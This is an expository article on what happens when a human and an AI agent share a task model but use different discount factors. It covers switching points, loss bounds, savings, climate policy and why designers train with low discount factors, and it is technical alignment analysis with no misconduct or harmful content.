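# Mismatched Discount Factors Between a Human and an AI Agent That Share the Same Task Model

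## The shared task and the two discount factors

A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of a reward's value remains, for a decision-maker, after each step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, a reward of 100 due next year counts as 90 today, and one due in two years counts as 81. Economists use discount factors to describe how people trade the present against the future. Engineers build them into AI agents, which are programs that choose a sequence of actions to collect as much reward as possible. When a person hands a task to such an agent, their discount factors may differ. The two can then prefer different actions even if they agree on every fact about the task and on how good every outcome is.

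*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Alice and Bob run a hotel together. If they leave it as it is, each earns $3 million a year. If they expand it, each loses $1 million in the year of construction and earns $6 million in every year after that. They agree on all of these figures, but Alice's discount factor is 2/3 per year and Bob's is 1/3. For Alice, keeping the hotel unchanged is worth $9 million in present value and expanding it immediately is worth $11 million. For Bob, the same two plans are worth $4.5 million and $2 million. Alice therefore prefers to expand now and Bob prefers never to, and no information they could share about the hotel would change this.

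### The decision model

The usual formal description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations the task can be in), a set of actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action) and a reward function, which gives a number for how good each action is in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The hotel has two states, expanded and not yet expanded, and because the result of each action is certain, every transition probability is 0 or 1.

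A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Following a policy produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the discounted sum of that stream is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ is the discount factor. Chance may affect the stream, so the value of a policy is the expected discounted sum: the average over all the ways the task could go, each weighted by its probability. The best policy is the one with the highest value. Since γ appears in the formula for value, nobody can say which policy is best until someone has supplied a γ.

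In a pure discount mismatch, the human and the AI agent have the same task model, which consists of the states, actions, transition probabilities and reward function, but the human's discount factor γ_H differs from the agent's discount factor γ_A. The agent follows the policy that is best at γ_A. The human's loss is the value of the human's own best policy minus the value of the agent's policy, both computed at γ_H. The loss is never negative, because no policy has a higher value at γ_H than the human's best one. If Alice owned her share alone and let an agent with Bob's discount factor manage it, the agent would not expand, and she would lose 11 − 9 = $2 million. An agent with Alice's discount factor working for Bob would expand, and he would lose 4.5 − 2 = $2.5 million.

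Textbooks and papers often treat the discount factor γ as part of the decision process. Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, list it with the states, actions, rewards and transitions, and *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) describes this as standard in reinforcement learning. Under that convention, a human and an agent with different discount factors face different decision processes, so "identical task model" has to mean identical apart from γ. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) makes a similar separation, defining the process by its states, actions, transitions and rewards and introducing γ afterwards. Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that economists include preferences and beliefs in a "model", while reinforcement learning researchers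 use the word for the transition probabilities and the reward function.

### Horizon, half-life and the length of a step

A discount factor γ is easier to interpret when converted to an effective horizon or a half-life. The effective horizon is the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 this is 100 steps, so a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth the same as 100 undiscounted rewards of 1. The effective horizon is only a rough guide to how far ahead matters, since about 37% of the total weight lies beyond step 100. The half-life is the delay at which a reward keeps half its weight, ln(0.5)/ln(γ), or about 69 steps at γ = 0.99. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a more general measure, the number of steps that covers all but a fraction ε of the total weight, which is log_γ(ε) rounded up. Setting ε to one half gives the half-life, rounded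 up.

Both figures are in steps, and a step can be any length of time. A daily discount factor raised to the power of 365 gives the equivalent yearly one.

| γ per day | Effective horizon | Half-life | The same γ per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 days | 6.6 days | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 days | 69 days | 0.026 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 days | 693 days | 0.69 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 days | about 19 years | 0.96 |

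An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 per day gives a reward one year away less than 3% of its full weight. A person with a discount factor of 0.97 per year gives the same reward 97% of its full weight, so the person is much more patient even though their discount factor is the smaller number.

Real systems take much shorter steps. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a γ of 0.95 with steps of a tenth of a second, for a horizon of two seconds. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. Its steps lasted 0.133 seconds, and a γ of 0.9993 gave it a horizon of about 180 seconds. With steps of one day, the same γ would give a horizon of nearly four years, so γ_H and γ_A can be meaningfully compared only when they refer to the same step. One way to put them on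 the same scale is to convert each γ into a discount rate, which Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, give as −ln(γ) per step, and then divide by the length of the step.

### What a discount factor can stand for

Discount factors with the same value can have different origins. In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) distinguish three: a preference about time, a chance that the process ends, and an artificial device used by the solution method.

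When treated as a preference, γ reflects how much less someone cares about later rewards than earlier ones. Alice and Bob differ in this preference, and neither is mistaken.

If discounting represents a hazard, γ is the probability that the task continues at each step, and 1−γ is the probability that it ends. A reward due after t steps then arrives with probability γ^t, so the expected total of the undiscounted rewards equals the discounted sum. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that this interpretation assumes the same risk in every state and after every action, which is often false. For example, a robot on a cliff path is more likely to meet an early end than a robot in a warehouse. The risk of death also doesn't seem to explain human impatience. According to Tannira and Bettencourt, mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times smaller than those measured in people and animals.

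Under the hazard reading, a difference in patience can look like a disagreement about facts. Suppose γ_H = 0.99 and γ_A = 0.95. An agent that had the human's discount factor, but wrongly assumed an extra 4% chance at each step that the task would end with no further reward, would make the same choices as the agent with γ_A, because 0.99 × 0.96 is about 0.95. An observer could not tell the two agents apart from their choices in this task. Evidence about how often such tasks end could correct the mistaken agent, but it would not change the impatient agent's choices. In a pure discount mismatch, both parties have the right transition probabilities, including any risk of ending, but weigh the future differently.

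γ can serve as a computational device without representing anyone's view of the future. If no reward exceeds r_max, discounting keeps the infinite sum to at most r_max/(1−γ), so the algorithm compares finite numbers. Discounting also makes value iteration, a standard solution method, converge. Value iteration starts from a guess at the value of each state and improves it in repeated sweeps, each of which multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, the error falls below 1% of its starting size within 44 sweeps, while guaranteeing the same reduction with γ = 0.99 takes 459 sweeps. Dewanto and Gallagher describe the resulting trade-off: a high γ slows learning, and a low γ leads to policies that perform badly over the long run. Engineers therefore tune γ. The OpenAI Five team resumed training an already skilled agent with longer horizons and found that it won more often,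 up to the longest horizons they tried, which were 6 to 12 minutes.

This is probably the most common origin of γ_A, since, as Tannira and Bettencourt observe, reinforcement learning practitioners mostly treat the discount factor as a setting to choose for computational convenience. An agent may therefore act on a time preference that no one intended. Its policy is the same as if someone had intended it, because the calculation depends only on the value of γ_A.

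### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

The weights γ^t define exponential, or geometric, discounting, in which each further step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion. Hyperbolic discounting instead gives a reward at delay t the weight 1/(1+kt), where a larger k means more impatience. This weight falls by a smaller proportion with each further step, and many psychologists find that it fits human choices better.

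Exponential discounting gives time-consistent preferences, meaning that a plan that is best today is still best when its later steps come due. Hyperbolic discounting does not. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a familiar example of inconsistency: many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but after thirty days they would rather have $100 at once than $110 the next day. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.2 per day, the $100 is worth 100/7 = 14.3 from thirty days away and the $110 is worth 110/7.2 = 15.3, so the person plans to wait. On the day itself, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 is worth 110/1.2 = 91.7. The preference flips when the $100 is five days away. An exponential discounter prefers the $110 at every distance if γ is above 100/110, or about 0.91 per day, and the $100 at every distance if γ is below that.

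The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that exponential discounting is the only time-consistent kind for anyone who reapplies the same weights to future delays at each new moment, and Lattimore and Hutter prove a version for decisions in discrete steps. Tannira and Bettencourt show that hyperbolic discounting can come from uncertainty about risk rather than a quirk of psychology. If a person discounts only for the hazard of losing the reward, and their beliefs about the hazard rate follow an exponential distribution, then the average of the exponential discount curves is exactly a hyperbola. Long delays reduce the reward's value less than a single fixed hazard would suggest, because a reward still available after a long wait probably faced a low hazard all along.

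A human whose own preferences reverse over time is harder for an agent to serve than one who is merely patient. If the human and the agent both discount exponentially, each is consistent over time, and the only conflict is between them. That conflict still resembles a preference reversal in one way. Gan and colleagues consider a decision-maker who must choose between a reward of 100 at step 3 and 110 at step 4, and whose discount factor drops from 0.95 to 0.75 after the first step. The decision-maker initially plans to wait for the 110 but abandons that plan one step later. They model this person as a series of separate players, one for each time step. Delegation has the same structure when a human with a discount factor of 0.95 makes the plan and an agent with a discount factor of 0.75 carries it out.

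### Where the mismatch sits within alignment

Research on value alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act on what its user wants, has mostly attributed misalignment to causes other than mismatched discount factors. The influential paper *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human who knows the reward function and a robot that does not. Both players receive the human's reward, so both benefit when the human teaches the robot the reward function. In the paper's account, AI "misalignment arises entirely from the information asymmetry" between the two, since people who could write down the correct reward function could program it in.

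That conclusion depends on both players in the game sharing one γ. Because they do, a robot that has learned the reward perfectly has the same objective as the human. If the robot had its own γ, it could know the reward function exactly and still pick a policy that the human would reject. Work on more specific errors in the reward does not address this case either. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), for example, studies an agent that treats the human's means as ends in themselves, a mistake that an agent with the true reward function would not make.

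Other researchers attribute the problem to differing beliefs. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, argue that users give bad instructions because they misjudge the machine. In their example, a user asks a household robot for tea and expects it to fetch the good leaves with a ladder, not knowing that the robot cannot climb. Given only that request, the robot would use the nearest leaves, which are poor. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the broader point that a human and an AI with the same tastes may decide differently if they hold different beliefs about the world. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), an employer who knows the true transition probabilities has to design payments for an agent that acts on wrong ones. A shared task model rules out all of these problems, because the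 human knows what the agent can do and both predict the same consequences from every action.

Time preference is part of what a person wants, so a wrong γ_A is a wrongly specified objective in the broad sense. But the usual safeguards check the reward function or the agent's model of the world, and here both are correct. The remedy has to start from the discount factor, which first requires treating the human's γ as an unknown to infer. A few models already do this. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (2024) concerns AI systems that help people keep up demanding routines such as physical therapy. It gives the human a separate discount factor, which the AI must infer, and gives the AI an action that raises this factor, making the person more patient.

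## How a different discount factor changes the best plan

The simplest case is a choice between a reward r now and a larger reward R after d steps. The later reward is worth γ^d × R today, so waiting is better when γ^d × R is more than r, which is the same as

γ > (r/R)^(1/d).

A switching point is a discount factor at which the best plan changes from one to another. For a choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 in ten steps, the switching point is 0.5^(1/10), or about 0.933. The later reward is worth 1.20 at γ = 0.95, so waiting is better, but only 0.70 at γ = 0.90, so taking the 1 is better. If a human with γ_H = 0.95 leaves this choice to an agent with γ_A = 0.90, the human gets 1 instead of 1.20. If the two discount factors are swapped, the agent waits, and the human gets a reward worth 0.70 to them instead of 1.

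A doubled reward is worth waiting for only if the delay is shorter than the decision-maker's half-life, which is about 13.5 steps at γ = 0.95 and 69 steps at γ = 0.99. If the human's discount factor is 0.99 and the agent's is 0.95, both would wait up to 13 steps for the doubled reward, and neither would wait 69 or more. For delays of 14 to 68 steps, the human would wait and the agent would not.

Experts who share a goal may differ in the same way. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, give the example of intensive care, where some doctors take patients off ventilators more quickly than others. They interpret the faster practice as a sign of a lower discount factor, because it gives priority to immediate changes in the patient's condition. They offer this as an illustration and do not measure the doctors' discount factors. Doctors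 who disagreed only about the risks could behave the same way.

### The hotel at any discount factor

In the hotel example of Bahmani and colleagues, the choice for each owner is between $3 million a year and a $1 million loss followed by $6 million a year. In millions, leaving the hotel alone is worth 3/(1−γ), and expanding now is worth

−1 + 6γ/(1−γ) = (7γ−1)/(1−γ).

The two are equal when 7γ − 1 = 3, so the switching point is γ = 4/7, or about 0.571. Alice's discount factor, 2/3, is above it and Bob's, 1/3, is below it.

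| Discount factor | Leave alone ($m) | Expand now ($m) | Loss from the wrong plan ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (Bob) | 4.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 4/7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 2/3 (Alice) | 9 | 11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 53 | 23 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 593 | 293 |

Under Alice's plan, Bob loses 56% of what his own plan would be worth to him. Under Bob's plan, Alice loses 18%.

An investor would find the same switching point by calculating a rate of return. Compared with leaving the hotel alone, expanding costs each owner $4 million this year (the $1 million loss plus the $3 million they would have earned) and brings in an extra $3 million in every later year, a return of 75% a year. Expanding is worthwhile for anyone whose discount rate is below 75% a year, which is equivalent to a discount factor above 1/1.75 = 4/7.

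The owners could also wait k years and then expand. Rearranging the formula that Bahmani and colleagues give for this plan, its value is

3/(1−γ) + γ^k × (7γ−4)/(1−γ).

The second term is the gain or loss from expanding, and each year of delay only shrinks it. A single owner should therefore expand at once if γ is above 4/7, and never if γ is below it. Delaying is best only when someone tries to serve both Alice and Bob.

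The size of the gap between γ_H and γ_A predicts the harm poorly in this task. If Alice had a discount factor of 0.99, an agent at 0.58 would expand at once, which is the best plan for her, but an agent at 0.57 would never expand, and she would lose $293 million.

### Why a finite task has finitely many switching points

The hotel has one switching point. Larger tasks can have many, but the number is finite if the task has finitely many states and actions. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) gives the argument. Under a fixed policy, the value of each state equals its immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This gives one linear equation per state, and solving these equations gives each value as a ratio of two polynomials in γ, such as (7γ−1)/(1−γ) for the hotel.

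The difference between the values of two policies is then also a ratio of polynomials, so it is zero at only finitely many discount factors unless the two policies are equally good at every γ. With S states and A actions, at most A^S policies assign one fixed action to each state, and for any γ at least one of these is a best policy. Since there are finitely many pairs of these policies, and each pair has finitely many crossings, there are finitely many switching points. Gan and colleagues show that the set of best policies stays the same between neighbouring switching points. Values change smoothly with γ, so for one policy to become better than another, their values must first be equal at some γ.

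Raising γ does not always shift the best plan towards later rewards, as a counterexample from Grand-Clément and Petrik shows. One plan gives a reward of 1 immediately. Another gives nothing now, 6 at the next step and −8 at the step after that, so its value is 6γ − 8γ². This is more than 1 only when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2. A very impatient decision-maker rejects the second plan because it gives too little weight to the 6, while a patient one rejects it because of the −8. A human with γ_H = 0.2 would lose nothing by using an agent with γ_A = 0.9, because both choose the immediate 1. An agent with γ_A = 0.4 has a discount factor closer to the human's, but it would choose the second plan, which is worth only 0.88 to the human.

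Grand-Clément and Petrik also prove that a task with only two policies can have any even number of switching points, placed anywhere between 0 and 1. They choose a chain of rewards so that the two policies have equal value at exactly those discount factors. For example, six states are enough for switching points at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

Descartes' rule of signs, from algebra, limits how many times the preference between two plans can switch as the discount factor changes. If we subtract one plan's rewards from the other's at each step, the plans can have at most as many switching points as the sequence of differences has sign changes. For the hotel, the differences are −4, +3, +3 and so on, with one sign change. In the counterexample, they are −1, +6, −8, with two. So if one plan gives less reward at first and more at every later step, there is at most one switching point, and only decision-makers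 with discount factors above it prefer that plan.

A higher discount factor also makes the best plan depend more on where actions lead. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, hold the states, actions and rewards fixed and count the policies that would be best under at least one set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0, barring ties, the only such policy is to take the action with the highest immediate reward in every state. Raising γ never removes a policy from this set. For γ close enough to 1, the set contains at least A^(S−2) policies, where A is the number of actions and S the number of states, unless every state offers the same highest reward. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

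### When a mismatch is harmless

If no switching point lies between γ_H and γ_A, or exactly at γ_A, the agent's best policy is also best for the human, who loses nothing from the mismatch. A finite task has a highest switching point, so this always holds when both discount factors are above it. A policy that is best for every γ close enough to 1 is called Blackwell-optimal, after David Blackwell, who proved in 1962 that every finite task has one.

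Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the level above which the best policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. If γ_H and γ_A are both above this level, the human loses nothing from the difference. For the hotel, the level is 4/7, so a human at 0.6 and an agent at 0.999 would both expand immediately.

The human can lose value even when a Blackwell-optimal policy is among the best at γ_A, because the agent might choose another policy that ties with it. The counterexample above includes a third plan worth 8γ/3 − 16γ²/9, which equals 1 at γ = 3/4 and is lower everywhere else. Taking the immediate 1 is a best plan at every γ from 1/2 upwards, but an agent at exactly 3/4 would be indifferent between it and the third plan. If the agent chose the third plan, a human at 0.9 would get 0.96 instead of 1. The Blackwell discount factor in this task is therefore 3/4.

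No single discount factor is high enough for every task. When the choice is between 1 now and 2 after a thousand steps, the switching point is about 0.9993, and longer delays move it closer to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive a safe level for any task whose rewards and probabilities are fractions, using only the number of states, the size of the rewards and the denominators. Because this level has to cover the worst task of a given size, it is far higher than most tasks need. For the hotel, it is about 1 − 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, although anything above 4/7 is high enough.

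The method of Yao and colleagues assumes that experts with different discount factors follow different policies, and they report that this assumption rarely fails in practice. This suggests that switching points are common in the kinds of task they studied, so harmless mismatches may be rare there, but it is little evidence of how much value is lost when the plan switches.

Language models provide an example of a harmless range of discount factors. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems by writing out their reasoning before answering (*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Each token of reasoning (a word or part of a word) counts as a step, and a correct answer after K tokens earns γ^K. Only correctness matters when γ = 1, but with a lower γ, a correct answer earns more if it takes fewer tokens.

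Suppose a model can use a short method that is right 80% of the time after 50 tokens, or a long one that is right 90% of the time after 100 tokens. The formula for two rewards at different dates, with r = 0.8, R = 0.9 and d = 50, gives a switching point of about 0.9976. Training favours the long method if γ is above this point and the short one if γ is below it. If the methods were equally accurate, any γ below 1 would favour the short one. Ayoub and colleagues prove this pattern more generally for tasks with a right-or-wrong reward at the end. If γ is close enough to 1, the best policy has the highest possible chance of success and, among the policies that achieve it, reaches correct answers in the fewest steps on average.

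In experiments by Ayoub and colleagues, discounting cut Qwen2.5 7B's average answer on grade-school problems from 218 to 170 tokens, while its accuracy stayed at 91%. The larger model Phi-4 wrote answers that were 33% to 43% shorter on four harder sets of problems. Its accuracy rose on three of them and fell by about one percentage point on the fourth. When γ was lowered further for a small model, its answers kept getting shorter but its accuracy could fall. A user who cares only about correct answers would lose little or nothing from mild discounting but could lose from stronger discounting. The mild discounting was chosen to preserve accuracy, though. Ayoub and colleagues tried several values of γ and kept the one with the shortest answers among those that preserved accuracy in training.

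### A limit on the loss

Someone who knows γ_H and γ_A but not the details of the task can still put an upper limit on the human's loss. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and R_max. Let π_H and π_A be the best policies for the human and the agent, and let V_H and V_A be values computed at γ_H and γ_A. The human's loss is V_H(π_H) − V_H(π_A).

The derivation uses two facts. A higher discount factor never lowers the value of a policy, since no reward is negative, and π_A has the highest value at γ_A. If the agent is less patient than the human, these facts give

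V_H(π_A) ≥ V_A(π_A) ≥ V_A(π_H).

The loss is therefore at most V_H(π_H) − V_A(π_H). Both terms concern the same policy and the same rewards, weighted by γ_H^t in one and γ_A^t in the other. The difference is largest if the policy earns R_max at every step, so

loss ≤ R_max × (1/(1−γ_H) − 1/(1−γ_A)).

If the agent is more patient, the same two facts give V_H(π_H) ≤ V_A(π_H) ≤ V_A(π_A). The loss is then at most V_A(π_A) − V_H(π_A), which leads to the same expression with the two fractions exchanged. In both cases

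loss ≤ R_max × |1/(1−γ_H) − 1/(1−γ_A)|,

or R_max times the difference between the two effective horizons.

The half of this result about a less patient agent is well known. Petrik and Scherrer, in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, prove it in the equivalent form R_max × (γ_H−γ_A)/((1−γ_H)(1−γ_A)), and the same term appears in a bound by Jiang and colleagues. Both papers study planners that deliberately use a lower discount factor than the one used to evaluate the plan, so neither covers a planner with a higher one.

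With R_max = 1, γ_H = 0.99 and γ_A = 0.95, the limit is 100 − 20 = 80, out of a possible 100. Losses nearly this large can happen. Suppose one plan gives a reward of 1 at each of the first 14 steps and nothing afterwards, while another gives nothing for 14 steps and 1 at every step after that. At 0.95 the early plan is worth 10.2 and the late plan 9.8, so the agent chooses the early one. To the human the early plan is worth 13.1 and the late one 86.9, a loss of about 74. The largest loss any task can cause at these two discount factors is 74.6, and the worst case always has this form, with the agent taking rewards before roughly its half-life instead of those after it.

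Petrik and Scherrer describe their bound as tight, meaning that it holds with equality in some problems. But in those problems it equals the difference between the best achievable values at γ_H and γ_A. That difference is largest when a task gives a reward of R_max at every step regardless of the actions taken, and in such a task the human loses nothing by delegating.

If the discount factors are swapped, so that the human's is 0.95 and the agent's is 0.99, the limit on the human's loss is still 80. But a human at 0.95 can never get more than 20 from any task, so the limit rules nothing out. This happens whenever the agent's effective horizon is at least twice the human's. The actual loss may still be small, but it can also be large. Suppose the early plan gives a reward of 1 at each of the first 68 steps, and the late plan gives 1 at every step after those. An agent at 0.99 would choose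 the late plan, and the human would get 0.6 instead of 19.4.

If some rewards are negative, the limit still works with R_max replaced by the gap between the highest and lowest rewards, because adding the same amount to every reward in an endless task changes the value of all policies equally. Hotel rewards range from −$1 million to $6 million, a gap of $7 million, and the effective horizons are 3 years for Alice and 1.5 for Bob. The limit is therefore $10.5 million for each of them, while their actual losses are $2 million and $2.5 million. The limit is uninformative for Bob because $10.5 million is the whole range of values that such rewards could give him.

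Knowing more about the task can give a tighter limit on the loss. If actions affect the immediate reward but not the next state, every discount factor above 0 gives the same best policy, and the loss is zero. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, identify several features of the rewards and transitions that limit the loss from planning over too short a horizon, even when the planner's model of the task is accurate.

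These limits assume that the agent finds its best policy exactly. An agent that only approximates it sometimes serves a patient human better with a lower γ. Petrik and Scherrer tested this with Tetris, where every cleared line counts equally whenever it is cleared. Their approximate method cleared about 4,000 lines per game at γ = 1 and a little over 20,000 at values between 0.84 and 0.88. Jiang and colleagues found a similar effect when a planner has to estimate transition probabilities from limited data, since a shorter horizon makes it less likely to base its plan on errors in the estimates. They point out that when the planner has an exact model, the only benefit of a lower γ is less computation.

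### Saving and spending

The number of switching points is finite only because the number of actions is finite. When a decision-maker can choose any amount, such as how much money to spend, the best plan may change with every small change in γ. If it does, any mismatch makes the agent's plan at least slightly worse for the human.

Take a person who starts with wealth W, spends part of it at each step and earns a fixed return on the rest. The reward from spending an amount c is its logarithm, ln c, which means that each doubling of spending adds the same amount of reward. The best plan is to spend a share 1−γ of the remaining wealth at every step, whatever the return. To see why, suppose that the value of having wealth W is ln(W)/(1−γ) plus a constant. The person then chooses c to maximise

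ln c + γ × ln(W−c)/(1−γ),

leaving out terms that do not depend on c. Spending slightly more adds 1/c to the first term and takes γ/((1−γ)(W−c)) from the second. These balance when c = (1−γ)W, and putting this back into the formula confirms the assumed form of the value.

An agent that manages the money at γ_A spends a share 1−γ_A instead. The harm is easiest to express as an equivalent cut in consumption: the percentage by which the human could reduce spending at every step, under their own best plan, and be no worse off than under the agent's plan. This percentage is 1 − e^(−x), where

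x = ln((1−γ_H)/(1−γ_A)) + (γ_H/(1−γ_H)) × ln(γ_H/γ_A).

| γ_H | γ_A | Share the human would spend | Share the agent spends | Equivalent cut in consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 10% | 1% | 76% |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 1% | 10% | 99.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 5% | 4% | 2.4% |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 1% | 2% | 27% |

If a human has a discount factor of 0.9 and their agent uses 0.99, the human would do equally well with 24% of the wealth and an agent that shared their discount factor. The more patient agent at first spends only a tenth of what the human wants. But the savings grow faster than they would under the human's plan, and from the 25th step onwards the agent spends more than the human would have. The human always gets at least a tenth of the amount they would have chosen, so the loss cannot reach 90% of their wealth.

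With the two discount factors swapped, the shortfall has no limit. At first the agent spends ten times as much as the human wants, and it soon runs down the wealth. At step 100 it spends about 1/1,400 of what the human would have spent, and the ratio keeps falling. A human with a discount factor of 0.99 still gives that step more than a third of its full weight.

In each of the last two rows of the table, the discount factors differ by 0.01, but one loss is more than ten times the other. Going from 0.95 to 0.96 lengthens the effective horizon from 20 steps to 25, while going from 0.99 to 0.98 cuts it from 100 to 50. The limit based on R_max does not apply to this problem because the logarithm of spending has no lowest value.

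### Time preference in climate economics

Climate policy involves a similar choice between spending now and having more later, and economists have tested how much the answer depends on patience. The 2006 Stern Review, led by the economist Nicholas Stern for the British government, called for large and immediate cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. It used a rate of time preference of 0.1% a year (a yearly discount factor of about 0.999 and an effective horizon of around 1,000 years). The American economist William Nordhaus objected that most of the Review's conclusions came from this choice. His own climate model, DICE, starts with a rate of 3% a year (a discount factor of about 0.97 and a horizon of about 34 years), which declines to about 1% over three centuries.

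Nordhaus ran DICE with both rates and changed nothing else. With his own rate, the best carbon price for 2005 was $17.12 per ton of carbon, and the best plan cut emissions by 6% in 2005 and 14% in 2050. With the rate of 0.1%, the best price was $159, and the plan cut emissions by 50% in 2015. The lower rate also increased saving throughout the economy, as in the savings problem. The world's net savings rate almost doubled, and current consumption fell by about 14%.

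The Stern Review's own estimate of the cost of carbon was higher still, at $311 per ton. It came from a different model, so the rest of the gap may have other causes.

Nordhaus then did a third run with the 0.1% rate of time preference and a higher curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The curvature was 1 in the first two runs, which is the logarithmic case, and 2.25 in the third. If the economy grows, a higher curvature gives less weight to gains for future generations, because they will be richer. In a simple growth model with a constant population, the interest rate equals the rate of time preference plus the curvature times the growth rate. With growth of 2% a year, the interest rate is 5% if time preference is 3% and the curvature is 1, and also if time preference is zero and the curvature is 2.5.

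In this third run the best carbon price fell back to $19.55, close to the original $17.12. Nordhaus preferred this combination to the Review's because it fits observed interest and savings rates. But the curvature is part of the reward function, so the decision-maker in the third run differs from the original in more than patience. Only the rise from $17.12 to $159 shows the effect of time preference alone.

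## When the agent is less patient than the human

Suppose that a person owns a renewable stock, such as a forest or a fishery, and lets an AI agent manage it. The agent can sell the stock now for 100, or keep it and harvest 5 at every step from the next one on. A sale ends the harvests for good. At discount factor γ, the harvests are worth

5γ + 5γ² + 5γ³ + … = 5γ/(1−γ),

which equals 100 when γ is 1/1.05, or about 0.952. This is the switching point. A human with γ_H = 0.99 values the harvests at 495 and wants to keep the stock. An agent with γ_A = 0.9 values them at 45 and sells. The human gets 100 instead of 495, a loss of 395.

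This stock yields 5% of its sale price per step. The human would keep any stock that yields more than about 1%, but the agent would keep only those that yield more than about 11%. If the agent managed many stocks, it would sell every one with a yield between those two figures, against the human's wishes.

The missed harvests take time to outweigh the sale. At the human's discount factor, they add up to only 47 ten steps after the sale, and they don't exceed the 100 it brought in until step 23. A human who reviews the results before then will think the agent made a good decision, and cannot get the stock back once the loss shows.

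Now suppose the owner can buy the stock back for 100 at any later step. Selling then amounts to borrowing 100 at 5% interest per step, because the buyer collects the harvests in the meantime. If the human notices the sale and reverses it after one step, the loss is about 4. After ten steps it is about 38, and after a hundred it is about 250. But the agent will never buy the stock back, since at γ_A = 0.9 it would be paying 100 for harvests worth 45, so the human still loses 395 if nobody intervenes.

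A mistake also does less harm when it leaves the agent in a position almost as good as the one it gave up. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2024) uses a measure from Jiang, Singh and Tewari called value-function variation, which is the difference in value between the best and worst states when the agent follows its own best policy, computed at γ_A. The human's loss is at most this difference times (γ_H−γ_A)/(1−γ_H). Owning the stock is worth 100 to the agent and having sold it is worth 0, so the human loses at most 900, compared with 9,000 under the general limit based on the size of the rewards. If the agent could return from any state to the best one in a single step with a penalty of c, the difference could not exceed c plus the highest reward for one step. The limit is therefore low for tasks where actions can be reversed quickly and with a small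 penalty, even if the agent is left alone.

### Why designers choose a low discount factor

Designers often judge a trained agent by its total undiscounted reward over an episode (one run of the task), so their γ_H is in effect 1. The agent usually learns with a γ of 0.99 or 0.995, according to *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026).

The choice of γ can be mechanical. *XQCfD* (2026), which presents a method for speeding up reinforcement learning with earlier data, uses a rule of thumb that sets the effective horizon to a fifth of the episode's length, but never below 20 steps or above 200. A 1,000-step episode therefore has an effective horizon of 200 steps and a γ of 0.995, so a reward at the last step carries about 0.7% of its full weight.

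One reason to use a low γ is that it can make learning more stable. Many agents learn the value of a state by adding the reward they receive to γ times their current estimate of the next state's value. Errors in that estimate spread to earlier states, and a lower γ dampens them. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis, says that γ should ideally come from the task, but that in practice agents built on neural networks generally perform much more stably with γ below 1, even if the objective has no discounting.

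A low γ can also reduce overfitting, which is the tendency to learn chance patterns in limited data. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, studied temporal-difference learning, the method of updating estimates just described. Let γ_e be the discount factor used to evaluate the agent. They proved that training with a lower γ gives exactly the same estimates as training with γ_e and adding a penalty of

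λ × (estimated value)², where λ = (γ_e−γ)/(2γ),

after rescaling the rewards and the learning rate. With γ_e = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, λ is 0.05. The penalty pulls estimates towards zero, so a few lucky rewards are less likely to produce a very high one. It is weaker for states that appear rarely in the data and absent for those that never appear. In their experiments, a lower γ accordingly helped less when the data covered the states unevenly.

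Amit and colleagues also trained simulated robots on at most 200,000 steps of experience and judged them by undiscounted reward. A γ of around 0.99 worked best with all 200,000 steps, and lower values generally worked better with less data. Since the designers' patience stayed the same throughout, the change in the best training γ came from the amount of data.

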